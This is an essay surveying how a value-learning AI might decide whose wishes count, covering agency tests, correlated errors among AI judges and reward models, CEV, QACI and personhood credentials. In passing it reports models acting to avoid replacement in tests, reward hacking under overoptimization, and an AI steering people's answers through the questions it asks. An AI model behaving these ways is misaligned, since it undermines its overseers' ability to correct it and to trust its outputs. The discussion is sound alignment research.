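The moral case for counting AI systems starts from the possibility that some models can feel. If they can, ignoring what they want could be a serious wrong, and the companies that profit from their work are badly placed to judge. Tests of agency won't show whether models can feel. Dung defines agency so that a being could score highest on every dimension without being conscious, and Kagan and colleagues think that only conscious agency gives a being moral status.

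Excluding AIs because of something they can't do is also risky, for the same reason it was with animals. Many models now plan and explain themselves better than a seven-year-old, so a rule that requires those abilities may include the model and exclude the child.

Knowing what a model seems to want also has a practical benefit, because it gives developers a better chance of predicting behavior such as acting to avoid replacement, which some models have done in tests. A model with an accepted way to object may also have less reason to object in other ways, though that assumes its preferences guide its behavior, which Zhou and Ackerman's results give some reason to doubt.

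These preferences change with the task, but that isn't a very good reason to ignore them. The supermarket customers in China were adults with values, even though their consistency in an experiment hardly predicted their consistency in the shop.

A better reason for a value learner not to count models' preferences is that developers can largely choose them. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a small model on the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its agreement with the assembly rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. Parents shape their children's values too, but no parent can quickly give a million adults new values. If a value learner counted models' preferences, a developer could add weight to its own wishes by training a model to share them, even without running extra copies.

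This objection is much stronger against letting those preferences help set the learner's aim than against sparing a model something it consistently avoids, when doing so burdens people little. For example, if a company keeps a model's old weights and the model turns out to be unable to benefit, the company has lost only some storage space.

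## Combining the tests: averages, unanimity and one-sided rules

Before giving a chatbot a say in an AI's aims, the AI's builders need a verdict on the chatbot, and the agency tests disagree about it. The builders could try to get one by combining the tests:

1. Unanimity counts only what passes every test.
2. Any-pass counts whatever passes at least one test.
3. Averaging gives each system a weight equal to its average score.
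4. Referral accepts the verdict where the tests agree and asks people where they don't.

### Four rules and five cases

The first table shows how five systems would probably do on four tests. Only the entries marked "measured" come from experiments. The others are presumed from each test's conditions.

| | Agent or device | Causal test | Consistency | Self-maintenance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
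| Healthy adult | Pass (presumed) | Pass (presumed) | Pass (measured) | Pass (presumed) |
| Three-month-old baby | Unclear | Pass (presumed) | Can't take it | Pass (presumed) |
| Nematode worm | Unclear | Pass (presumed) | Pass (measured, for the average worm) | Pass (presumed) |
| Faithful upload | Pass (presumed) | Pass (presumed) | Pass (presumed) | Unclear |
| Chatbot with fixed weights | Pass (presumed) | Fail (presumed) | Pass (measured) | Fail (presumed) |

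Some of these entries are generous. The adult passes the consistency test only if the threshold is low, since more than half of the Dutch panel scored below the 0.95 that Varian suggested. The worm passes the causal test because *Agency from a causal perspective*, a forum post, counts even bacteria as goal-directed agents. The upload's last entry is unclear because Barandiaran and colleagues require an agent to help sustain itself, which an upload may not do.

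For the average, a pass counts as 1, an unclear verdict as ½, and a fail or a missing score as 0. Only a clear pass counts towards unanimity.

| | Unanimity | Any-pass | Average | Referral |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Healthy adult | In | In | 1 | In |
| Three-month-old baby | Out | In | 0.625 | Ask people |
| Nematode worm | Out | In | 0.875 | Ask people |
| Faithful upload | Out | In | 0.875 | Ask people |
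| Chatbot with fixed weights | Out | In | 0.5 | Ask people |

The adult gets the same result under every rule, as the harmlessness claim predicts, and everything else depends on which rule the builders choose.

Averaging the tests gives the worm more weight than the baby. Leaving out the test that the baby can't take raises the baby's average to 0.83, which is still lower than the worm's. If that test is counted, the chatbot could also score higher than the baby. *Agency from a causal perspective* lists characters played by language models as agents, and if the chatbot passed the causal test on those grounds, its average would rise to 0.75.

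Using the tests' raw scores instead of passes and fails doesn't help, because the scores have different scales. A hundred random moves on Orseau and colleagues' grid had an 8% probability of coming from an agent, while random choices in the Dutch experiment averaged 0.659 for consistency. Averaging the two scores would give a program that does everything at random about 0.37.

Referral sends every case except the adult back to people. This needn't take long, because they could decide about all babies or all worms at once, but it leaves the baby in roughly the same position as the delegation reply did.

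### The arithmetic of agreement

Suppose five tests each wrongly reject 5% of true agents and wrongly accept 5% of non-agents, and their errors are independent. A true agent passes all five with probability 0.95^5, or about 0.774, so requiring unanimity wrongly rejects about 23% of true agents. A non-agent passes all five with probability 0.05^5, or about 3 in 10 million.

| Rule | True agents wrongly rejected | Non-agents wrongly accepted |
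| --- | --- | --- |
| One test | 5% | 5% |
| Unanimity | 23% | 0.00003% |
| Any-pass | 0.00003% | 23% |
| Majority of the five | 0.12% | 0.12% |

Referral would cause almost no mistakes of its own, but people would have to decide the cases of 23% of true agents. If the errors fell independently on 8 billion humans, about 1.8 billion of them would be referred.

Unanimity keeps out almost all non-agents in these figures, but it does much worse if the tests can share an error. If there is also a 1% chance that something about a non-agent fools all five tests at once, unanimity wrongly accepts about 1% of non-agents, roughly 32,000 times as many as before. Adding a sixth test with the same flaw wouldn't help. Referral would fail in the same cases, because the tests would all agree and the AI would never ask anyone.

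Measuring how often pairs of tests go wrong together isn't enough to catch an error that all the tests share. Suppose there are three tests and a batch of thermostats of four equally common types. One type passes all three tests, and each of the others passes a different single test. In a second batch, also of four equally common types, one type passes no test, and each of the others passes a different pair. In both batches, each test wrongly accepts half the thermostats, and any two tests both wrongly accept a quarter of them, as they would if their errors were independent. But a unanimity rule accepts a quarter of the first batch and none of the second.

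*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves this point in general and measures its effect on language models. All 67 models in the study failed on the same 17 of 330 maths problems (5.2%). A statistical model fitted to the correlation between every pair of them predicted 2.3%. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%, but Chen found a similar gap on programming tasks.

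Agreement between AI judges is also weaker evidence than it looks. For Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine language models from seven model families judged whether one sentence followed from another, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. If J judges have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, they are worth about

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

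independent judges. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine were worth about 2.2. No number of similar judges could be worth more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, where independent judges would have been right 99.99% of the time. Some of these errors may be debatable, since the sample deliberately included sentences that people disagree about.

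Better models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to make the same mistakes. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

Kohli's results offer some support for referral. Human annotators on the same kinds of question were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, so they seem to share fewer mistakes.

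### What searching does to a shared error

A 1% error, which might be tolerable if non-agents turned up at random, is much more serious when somebody is looking for non-agents that pass the tests. Suppose a company would profit from programs that pass all five tests but have no goals of their own, perhaps because each program would get a vote that the company controls. With the 1% shared error, the company would have to try about 100 random programs to find one, compared with about 3 million if the tests' errors were independent.

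The company needn't understand the flaw or intend to exploit it. Any score partly reflects what it is supposed to measure and partly reflects error. The highest scorer on a long list tends to be really good, to have a large error in its favor, or both. Longer lists tend to contain larger errors. An AI that tries to satisfy as many agents as possible could exploit the flaw by accident, by making easily pleased things that barely pass the tests.

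Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out what happens when several judges score the same candidates. Suppose each judge's error is the sum of a part c that all the judges share and a part u of its own. For J judges,

variance of the error in the average score = Var(c) + Var(u) / J

average disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1) / J

Adding judges shrinks the second part of the error but not the shared part. The disagreement doesn't depend on c, so judges can agree closely and all be badly wrong. Afrin and Shihab prove that nobody can detect the shared part from the judges' scores alone. If five tests all rate a device one point too high, their scores are the same as they would be if the device were one point higher in agency.

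If v is the variance of the error in the average score, and someone picks the best of K candidates, the average score will overstate the winner's quality by at most about

√(2v ln K)

on average, provided that large errors are rare enough. Let Var(c) be 0.25 and Var(u) be 0.75. With five tests, v is 0.40, so the limit is 1.36 for 10 candidates and 2.35 for 1,000. With a hundred tests, v falls only to about 0.26, and the limit for 1,000 candidates is 1.89. So a hundred tests facing a thousand candidates have a worse guarantee than five tests facing ten.

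### Evidence from reward models

Researchers have studied this problem most closely in reward models, which learn from human preferences to score a language model's answers. Developers then train the language model to get high scores, and if they train it long enough, the scores may keep rising while the answers get worse.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained groups of five reward models on the same data from different random starting points. A much larger reward model stood in for human judgement. They then had a language model write up to 12,500 answers to each prompt and picked the one with the highest combined score, using three rules:

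| Rule for combining five scores | Closest rule for agency tests | Result when 25% of the training labels were wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Take the mean | Averaging | The chosen answers eventually got worse |
| Take the lowest score | Unanimity | No such decline |
| Take the mean and subtract a penalty for disagreement | Averaging, with caution about disputed cases | No such decline |

When Coste and colleagues trained the language model on the combined scores instead of using them to pick from its answers, the two cautious rules reduced the problem. The rules prevented it only when training also included a small penalty for moving too far from the original model.

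This is good evidence for unanimity when the tests make different mistakes. If the lowest score is used, an answer can't score well just because one reward model overrates it. But the five models differed only in random details of their training, and the "human" judgement came from another model.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used real human preferences to train 25 reward models for each task and model size. On ordinary answers, all 25 were about equally accurate. But when two reward models built on separately trained language models each picked the best of 16 answers, they chose different ones more than half the time. Training a language model to score highly on one reward model made the reward models disagree even more.

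Combining five reward models improved results on a summarising task. Summaries picked by the largest single reward models beat the original language model's 85.3% of the time, and a group of five built on separately trained models raised this to 90%. Some mistakes remained because all five models made them. Lists made up about 8% of the answers in the preference data for a chatbot, but about half of the chatbot's own answers after it was trained on the group's combined score. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for quality, and got shorter and left out numbers when it was for factual accuracy.

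Newer work hasn't found a formula that fixes this. Afrin and Shihab had five judges pick the best of 32 attempts at school maths problems, and compared six rules for combining the judges or choosing between them. Five judges did slightly better than one, but no rule picked clearly better answers than the plain mean. The model writing the answers solved only 3% of the problems, so the experiment could easily have missed a small difference. Kohli tried standard methods that give more weight to accurate judges. Even with access to the correct answers, they closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

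### Do agency tests share their mistakes?

The percentages don't carry over to agency tests. Nobody knows how often an agency test is wrong, because there are no known correct answers to check it against, and nobody has trained a system to fool one. The 5% in the arithmetic above is only an illustration.

The tests also differ more than Coste and colleagues' reward models did, because each examines something different. Chen's results suggest that this kind of variety is useful, since combining models helps when they fail on different questions. For example, the surgical patient who is awake but can't move would still pass the self-maintenance test because she is alive.

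We still have reason to expect the tests to share mistakes. Researchers would probably reject any test that failed healthy adults or passed rocks, so these examples shape all the tests, much as the same preference data shaped all the reward models. Agreement about healthy adults is therefore like the reward models' agreement on ordinary answers, and it gives us little information about how the tests will behave on a newly designed mind.

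The tests should all be wrong together about babies or people with dementia no more often than usual, but the owners of uploads and AI systems can search through many versions for one that wrongly passes every test. Requiring unanimity may therefore be least reliable at excluding the systems that builders most want to exclude.

### Rules that certify only one answer

If combining the tests can't remove every error, the builders can choose which kind of error to risk. In *Nonperson Predicates* (2008), Yudkowsky proposed a rule of this kind for an AI that predicts people by modeling them. A sufficiently detailed model of a person might itself be a person, and the AI might create and delete billions of them while testing its ideas.

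A nonperson predicate is a rule that clears some computations as safe to run. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Nonperson predicate*, it returns either "Don't know" or "Definitely not a person". It may return "Don't know" for a calculator, but it must never clear a person. The AI can use several such rules and safely run a computation if any one of them clears it. This approach avoids having to define exactly what a person is. A rule that cleared programs with less than a kilobyte of memory would probably be safe, and it would cover any simulated thermostat an owner could make. But it wouldn't help with a detailed model of a human being, and Yudkowsky admits he has no nontrivial rule.

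The standard has to be extremely high because the errors add up. If each of five rules wrongly cleared one person in a million, an AI that trusted any one of them could wrongly clear up to five in a million. If it considered a trillion models that were people, it could create and delete up to five million of them.

The builders also can't use an agency test as a nonperson predicate by assuming that whatever fails it is not a person. True agents sometimes fail the tests, and Yudkowsky's concern is whether the model is conscious, which a test of agency doesn't measure.

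A conservative concept boundary works in the opposite direction, by certifying only what closely resembles the known examples. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* gives the example of a category said to include 3, 5, 13 and 19 but not 4, 14 and 28. "Odd numbers" fits, but it also lets in –1 and numbers billions of digits long. "Odd numbers from 3 to 19" is narrower, and "prime numbers from 3 to 19" is narrower still. The rule should be as narrow as possible while remaining simple, so a bare list of the four examples doesn't qualify.

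If healthy adults are the examples of agents, and rocks and thermostats are the counterexamples, the rule "anything that pursues goals" fits all of these cases but also counts shopping programs as agents. The narrower rule "living adult humans" excludes a million copies of an upload, but also babies.

Arbital also suggests that an AI could show unusual cases to its user before acting. This is better than asking the user only when the tests disagree, because a program designed to exploit a flaw the tests share might pass all of them and still look nothing like the examples. But Arbital warns that a powerful search may also find a loophole in the definition of "unusual", and that users can make mistakes when checking.

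### Protection and votes

Whether the builders should prefer a strict or a lenient rule depends on what they will use the verdict for. If p is the probability that something is a true agent, letting it in is the better bet when

p > cost of wrongly letting it in / (cost of wrongly letting it in + cost of wrongly leaving it out)

Suppose a company wants to run painful-looking experiments on a new kind of digital mind. Protecting the mind wastes some of the company's time if it can't be harmed, but leaving it unprotected may be a serious wrong if it can. Let p be the chance that the mind can suffer. If the second mistake is 100 times as bad as the first, the company should protect the mind whenever p is above about 1%. Because p is about suffering rather than agency, passing any agency test would be only one possible reason for caution.

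Now suppose we are deciding whether the mind should join the electorate, the group whose wishes help to set an AI's aims. Letting in one non-agent makes little difference, but if we let in a kind of program that its owner can copy a billion times, the copies could outvote everyone else. If that mistake is 100 times as bad as leaving out a true agent, the mind should get a vote only if p is above 99%. A mind with p at 50% would therefore be protected but would not get a vote.

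People will disagree about how bad each mistake is. Moret, who wants an AI to extrapolate the wishes of all sentient beings, would presumably say that leaving an animal out of the electorate is far worse than this example assumes. A strict rule can also exclude people whom nobody meant to exclude. If unanimity wrongly rejected 23% of adults, those with the most erratic choices would probably be the first to lose their say.

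A lenient rule for protection has drawbacks too. If protecting a program means that nobody may switch it off, a mistake could leave a dangerous AI running. Builders could reduce this risk by protecting possible minds from pain without promising to keep them running.

In Kosoy's later design, errors in either direction are unsafe, because the AI discards the truth whether the test misses the user or counts her cat as a second user.

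In most other designs, builders can keep separate lists. A commenter under Yudkowsky's post pointed out that an AI can use one definition for sentient beings and another for those whose wishes it extrapolates. Most countries do something similar with children, who have legal protection from birth but usually can't vote until 18.

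## Finding humans without a test of agency

The builders of an AI could draw up a list of people without testing anyone for agency, much as polling officials check names against a register compiled from dates of birth, addresses and nationalities. They could specify who is on the list by species and date, by a record that one person left behind, or by the role someone plays in a conversation. If that works, the harmlessness claim would not depend on its second premise, that every agency test counts healthy adults as agents. The builders would still have to find out what the people on the list want, though, and that might require a theory of agency.

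### Everyone alive on the day

Yudkowsky would base CEV on the humans alive now, according to Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*. This settles many disputed cases, because it includes a newborn and a woman with advanced dementia and excludes a worm and a chatbot, whatever any of them would score on an agency test.

Excluding the dead is harder to justify than excluding animals. Some of them contributed to the project, such as the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in the 1960s about machines that design better machines. Their extrapolated wishes would also probably be less strange to us than a squirrel's. Yudkowsky leaves them out because "the people who are still alive" is a simple criterion that includes everyone involved in today's politics. The AI can later include a dead person, such as the physicist Leo Szilard, if most living people would want that on reflection,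 and the dead can't object if they are left out.

But Yudkowsky would include cryonics patients, whose bodies or heads are in cold storage in the hope of revival, provided that someone could revive them. He gives the same reasons as for small children, including their presence in the future and the offence their relatives might take. The point about relatives would also apply to Szilard, and frozen patients will be present only if somebody revives them, which may be up to the AI. Whether revival is possible depends on how much of the brain survived the freezing and on technology that nobody has yet. So this rule also has borderline cases, but there are only a few hundred cryonics patients, and nobody could quickly add a billion more.

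A commenter on the same page doubted that "everyone alive, equally" is an obvious place to draw the line. Others might want to count everyone who has ever lived, or future generations, or to weight people by their current influence. The commenter argued that equal weights are an odd choice if the aim is to avoid a fight, because they take influence away from nearly every researcher, investor and regulator who could obstruct the project.

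Yudkowsky worries that most people might turn out to be selfish. Suppose 90% of humanity would, even after reflection, accept a world in which they could own and hurt artificial people. Arbital describes a check for this, in which the AI works out everyone's CEV and then predicts whether the project's contributors, as extrapolated, would approve the result. If they would not, the AI tries again, leaving out any part of a person's extrapolated will that would ignore other people if it had unchecked power. If the extrapolated contributors would reject that result too, the AI shuts down.

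This check adds a test of character to a rule that originally used only a species and a date. It's unclear how a newborn would do on the test, because a newborn has no settled attitude to other people and the result would depend on which upbringing the AI imagined.

Extrapolation also needs a model of how each person makes decisions. In a simple case, a friend asks you for orange juice, you find only lemonade in the fridge, and you bring that, because you can guess what the friend would have said. It's harder to help someone who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. Yudkowsky suggests several ways to do it:

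1. Offer all three at once and see which one the person takes.
2. Measure which pizza they enjoy most.
3. Let them choose their own toppings, and make sure that none is poisonous.
4. Work out what they would ask for after learning that their preferences go in a circle.

These can give different answers. The third needs hardly any theory, but using it means giving up on finding out what the person really prefers, and an AI reshaping the world can't leave every decision open.

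### The person behind a record

The builders could instead pick out a single person and leave the philosophy to them. Nick Bostrom calls this kind of approach indirect normativity, where the builders specify a way to find out what is good rather than specifying the answer themselves. Christiano (2012) offered a precise version in *A formalization of indirect normativity* but said it wasn't an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

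The builders first record in detail what a person perceives and does, and take the simplest model that reproduces the record. They then define a hypothetical situation in which this person has a very powerful computer and as much time as they like. The AI's goal is whatever goal the person would eventually write down. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* gives the same idea as a definition, in which w is a possible world:

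U(w) = how good the person would judge w to be after an ideal process of reflection

The AI can make a reasonable guess about the result without running the whole process, much as you can predict that an honest friend would refuse a bribe without simulating their brain.

This approach has a clear advantage over learning from behaviour. If a man takes sugar pills for his cough, an AI that studies his shopping will infer that he values sugar pills. Given time to reflect, he could read the medical trials and change his mind. Nobody has to decide beforehand whether babies or dogs are agents, because he can spend a few thousand years on the question. But this approach is the delegation reply with one adult instead of several billion, so the result depends heavily on which adult the builders choose.

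It also depends on the record leading to the right model. Christiano (2011) points out in *Hazards for formal specifications* that the simplest explanation of what someone did may not be a description of that person. A human brain has something like 100 trillion connections, so describing it with even one bit per connection would take 100 trillion bits. But about 820 bits are enough to pick out any point in the history of the observable universe, down to the smallest lengths and times that physicists use. If the universe runs on simple, deterministic laws from a simple start, then specifying those laws, that start and where to look is a much shorter way to reproduce the record than describing the brain.

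That model describes exactly what the man did, but it cannot take as input a question that nobody asked him. The "here" might also refer to a place inside a simulation, whose owner could decide what he answers. This resembles the attack that Kosoy's classifier is meant to prevent.

There's also a moral problem. If guessing isn't good enough and the AI has to run the model in detail, it may create a mind and keep it at a desk for several thousand years. Yudkowsky proposed the nonperson predicate to prevent this.

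### Swapping a question in a file

Tamsin Leake, of the research group Orthogonal, proposed a scheme called QACI ("question-answer counterfactual interval") that does give the AI somewhere to put the question. Leake took the idea of a user in the AI's past from Kosoy's PreDCA, but wanted more assurance that the AI would find the intended human and not, say, a nearby fly or the process of evolution. QACI therefore has the AI look for a file instead of an agent.

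1. Before anyone starts the AI, a computer generates a very large file of random data, and a person looks at it. It is only noise, so the person does nothing.
2. If the file had contained a readable question, the person would have spent about a week on it and then saved an answer in a form that is easy to recognise.
3. The AI looks for short, fast programs that can find the file in a complete description of the world and replace it.
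4. The AI replaces the noise with a real question, such as a request for a good way to score its possible actions. It works out what would have happened next and reads the answer.

In symbols, if w is the world, q the file and r everything else, the AI needs a program f that takes the world apart and a program g that puts it back together around a new question q′:

f(w) = (q, r)
g(q′, r) = w′

As a check, f should also find q′ in the altered world w′. The file has to be large so that nothing else matches it. A gigabyte is 8 billion bits, so the probability that another random gigabyte would match is 1 in 2^8,000,000,000.

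A week isn't long to work out what a superintelligence should do, so the person can answer by sending notes to another imagined week. Fifty-two weeks in a row give the person a year to think, though they start each week with the same memories and know about the earlier weeks only from the notes. Running several weeks in parallel protects the scheme if the person has a serious accident in one of them.

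The finished answer is a formula that scores actions, so the AI never has to infer anyone's goal from their behavior. Leake expects a reasonable person to ask for something like a world in which people can keep reflecting and choosing, rather than a particular outcome. As in Christiano's version, the baby, the dog and the upload get whatever that person decides to give them.

Another AI could fill the future with forged answers, so Leake has the AI take the signed answer that comes soonest after the question. Leake doesn't know whether superintelligences elsewhere in the universe could forge the question file. Leake also lists as an open problem what to do if someone launches a dangerous AI during the imagined week. A commenter thought the scheme constrains the AI so much that the AI would have to be strongly superintelligent for the scheme to work at all.

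Another, more ordinary danger is that someone given a week to write a formula for scoring every possible action would probably ask a chatbot for help. The AI would find the right file, but much of the answer could come from a language model.

To exclude programs that find the file in some unintended way, Leake suggests requiring programs to be "consequentialist agents trying to locate the blob in the way we want", where the blob is the file. This would also bring agency back into the proposal, because it would require a formal definition of an agent.

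### The concept a model has already learned

A trained AI may have its own concept of a human, so its builders could point to that concept instead of defining one. John Wentworth argues for this in *Alignment By Default*, starting with the example of trees. A simulation of every molecule in a forest contains everything there is to know about the trees, but it doesn't mark which molecules belong to a tree. Neural networks do seem to represent trees, since researchers have found single neurons, or simple combinations of a few, that respond to them.

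Wentworth explains this by calling "tree" a natural abstraction, a summary of the information about an object that matters far away from it. A tree's presence might make a predictable difference a mile away, but the exact position of a molecule in its bark does not. Any system that has to predict a lot with limited memory will tend to learn summaries like this. "Human" should be one of them, with values as a property of humans, roughly as a branching pattern is a property of a tree.

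The argument gives us good reason to expect a model to recognise typical humans, but less reason to expect it to handle unusual ones as we would like. If Helen's upload sends the same emails she would have sent, its effects on the office across town are much like hers, so a concept based on distant effects might include the upload, while one based on photographs probably wouldn't. A large model could easily have learned both concepts, along with the legal idea of a person and the idea of a character in a novel, and somebody would have to choose which one to use.

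Values are harder to find than humans. Wentworth gives about a 70% chance that systems trained to predict end up with a simple internal representation of human values, but only about a 10% chance that the whole route to an aligned AI works. One difficulty is that nobody knows what kind of mathematical object to look for, which might be a ranking of outcomes, a set of habits or something nobody has thought of. A theory of agency is supposed to identify the right kind, so a builder who found the humans without one would still need one to find their values.

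In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Wentworth imagines finding the right concept inside an AI, finding the process it uses to search for plans, and connecting the two. He guesses that "what the user intends" will be easier to express in the AI's own terms than "human values". He doesn't think the method is robust enough to try on a superintelligence, because aiming one at a concept that is only nearly right could be disastrous.

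### Roles in a conversation

Companies that run chatbots already have to decide whom the chatbot should listen to, mostly by role. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, which sets out how its model Claude should behave, names three kinds of principal: Anthropic itself, the operators who build products on Claude, and the users who talk to it. Whether someone is an operator or a user depends on their role in the conversation, not on what kind of entity they are, so a principal can be another AI. When Claude gives tasks to copies of itself, it acts as their operator or user. A document or web page that contains instructions is not a principal, even if a human wrote it.

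OpenAI has used a similar arrangement in its Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's formal framework for model behaviour. In an earlier version, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec to Better Balance User Freedom with Safety Guardrails*, the company's own rules came first, then developers' instructions, then users'. A message's priority in this arrangement depends on the channel it arrives through.

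This avoids many hard questions. Neither company has to decide whether a shopping program is an agent before letting it send its model a request. But the kind of entity still matters somewhat. Anthropic has Claude treat a user as an adult member of the public by default, and adjust if there are signs that the user is a child. OpenAI's revision of October 2026 makes faithfulness to human intent the foundation of the whole document. If the user is a program, a model that follows this will presumably have to look for the person the program works for.

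Identifying people by their roles also leaves some out. When a father asks Claude about sleep training, neither his baby nor the neighbour who will hear the crying is a principal. Anthropic's constitution deals with this by separating the people whose instructions Claude should follow from those whose interests it should give weight to.

LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, is less satisfied with such arrangements. LaCroix treats alignment as a principal-agent problem, like the one between carers and patients, and argues that an AI can serve one group of principals very well at the expense of others. In predictive policing, people in heavily policed neighbourhoods are the most affected by the software and the least able to correct it. So who counts as a principal in practice depends on who has access to the system, and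 babies have none. LaCroix treats who counts as a question of governance that better engineering can't settle alone.

### Proving that somebody is there

A role doesn't show whether a human is behind it, and people are poor judges of this. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), 786 people worked by text chat in groups of three and then said whether their teammates were human. Overall, they did no better than chance. They labelled AI teammates as human 358 times and as AI 217 times, and they labelled human teammates as AI 245 times.

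Personhood credentials, which Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues described in a 2024 paper, are meant to solve this problem. An issuer checks in person that someone is human and hasn't enrolled before, then gives them one cryptographic credential. The holder can use it to prove to a website that a person holds the account without revealing which person. Each website sees a different pseudonym, so the websites and the issuer can't trace what someone does even if they work together. The design relies on the paper's claim that AI can't pass for a human in person or break good cryptography.

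For a value learner, such credentials would limit manufactured votes. Helen could run 8.6 billion copies of her upload, but they would share one credential. The credentials would help her baby only if issuers enrolled babies and trusted parents to hold their babies' credentials.

The largest scheme of this kind is World, which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, helped to found. It scans people's irises with a metal sphere, accepts only adults, and had enrolled more than 10 million of them by 2025. Spain's data protection authority ordered it to stop scanning in 2024, and in 2025 a Kenyan court ordered it to delete the biometric data it had collected there. Critics also object to Altman profiting from a way to verify who is human when OpenAI's products make that hard to tell.

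Other criticisms apply to any scheme. People without documents, or who live far from an office, may be unable to enrol, and a single issuer could shut anyone out. Several issuers would reduce that power, but someone who enrolled with five of them could vote five times, and the privacy protections would make this hard to notice. Poor people may also sell their credentials. If each sold for $30, a side that was 60,000 votes behind could buy enough to draw level for $1.8 million.

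Holders can also give a credential to an AI agent. The paper lists this as a benefit because a website could then check that the agent works for a real person. But the credential wouldn't show which of the agent's choices that person would have made.

### Asking instead of inferring

Every rule of this kind has that gap. A date of birth, a file or an iris scan can identify the woman who ordered tea, but a builder who then infers her goals from her behavior still has to rule out the interpretation that she hates tea.

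The obvious reply is that the robot can ask her. If she says she would like tea, it can bring her tea without computing a utility function, and if the request is unclear, it can ask again. Waiters and plumbers do this without a theory of agency. The October 2026 Model Spec also treats instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value. Her words are behaviour too, and they are consistent with her always saying the opposite of what she wants. But we can rule this out by assuming that people mostly mean what they say. We all make that assumption every day, and it is much weaker than an estimate of how well she pursues her goals.

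This reply seems right to me for small tasks, such as ordering a coffee, but instructions for larger tasks leave more unsaid. A woman who tells an AI to book a family holiday may leave 40 choices open, from the flight times to whether her mother gets a ground-floor room. If the AI has a 95% chance of guessing each one right, and the guesses are independent, it gets all 40 right only about 13% of the time. Asking her about every choice would take nearly as long as booking the holiday herself. So the AI has to guess, and to do that well it needs some model of what she wants and where she tends to misjudge it, such as how long a layover her children can stand.

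An AI can also affect the answers it gets by choosing which questions to ask and in what order. If it gains from an easy answer, it has a reason to ask in a way that produces one. Christiano and Leake avoid this by having the AI consult a person who is out of its reach, in an imagined situation or in the past. But the AI must then predict what the person would say instead of asking them, so it can't check its predictions against their actual answers.

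Delegation between machines weakens the reply further. Under a role-based rule, a holiday agent can pass the woman's request to a flight agent, which passes it to a payment agent, and each can obey its own principal perfectly. If each hand-off preserves what she meant nine times in ten, a chain of five preserves it about 59% of the time. The last agent could ask its principal for clarification, but that principal is another program.

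Some people, such as babies, can't give instructions. A robot can ask a baby's parents what he wants, and they may say that he wants to be picked up. They learned that by watching him, and they have no more direct way of finding out than the robot does.
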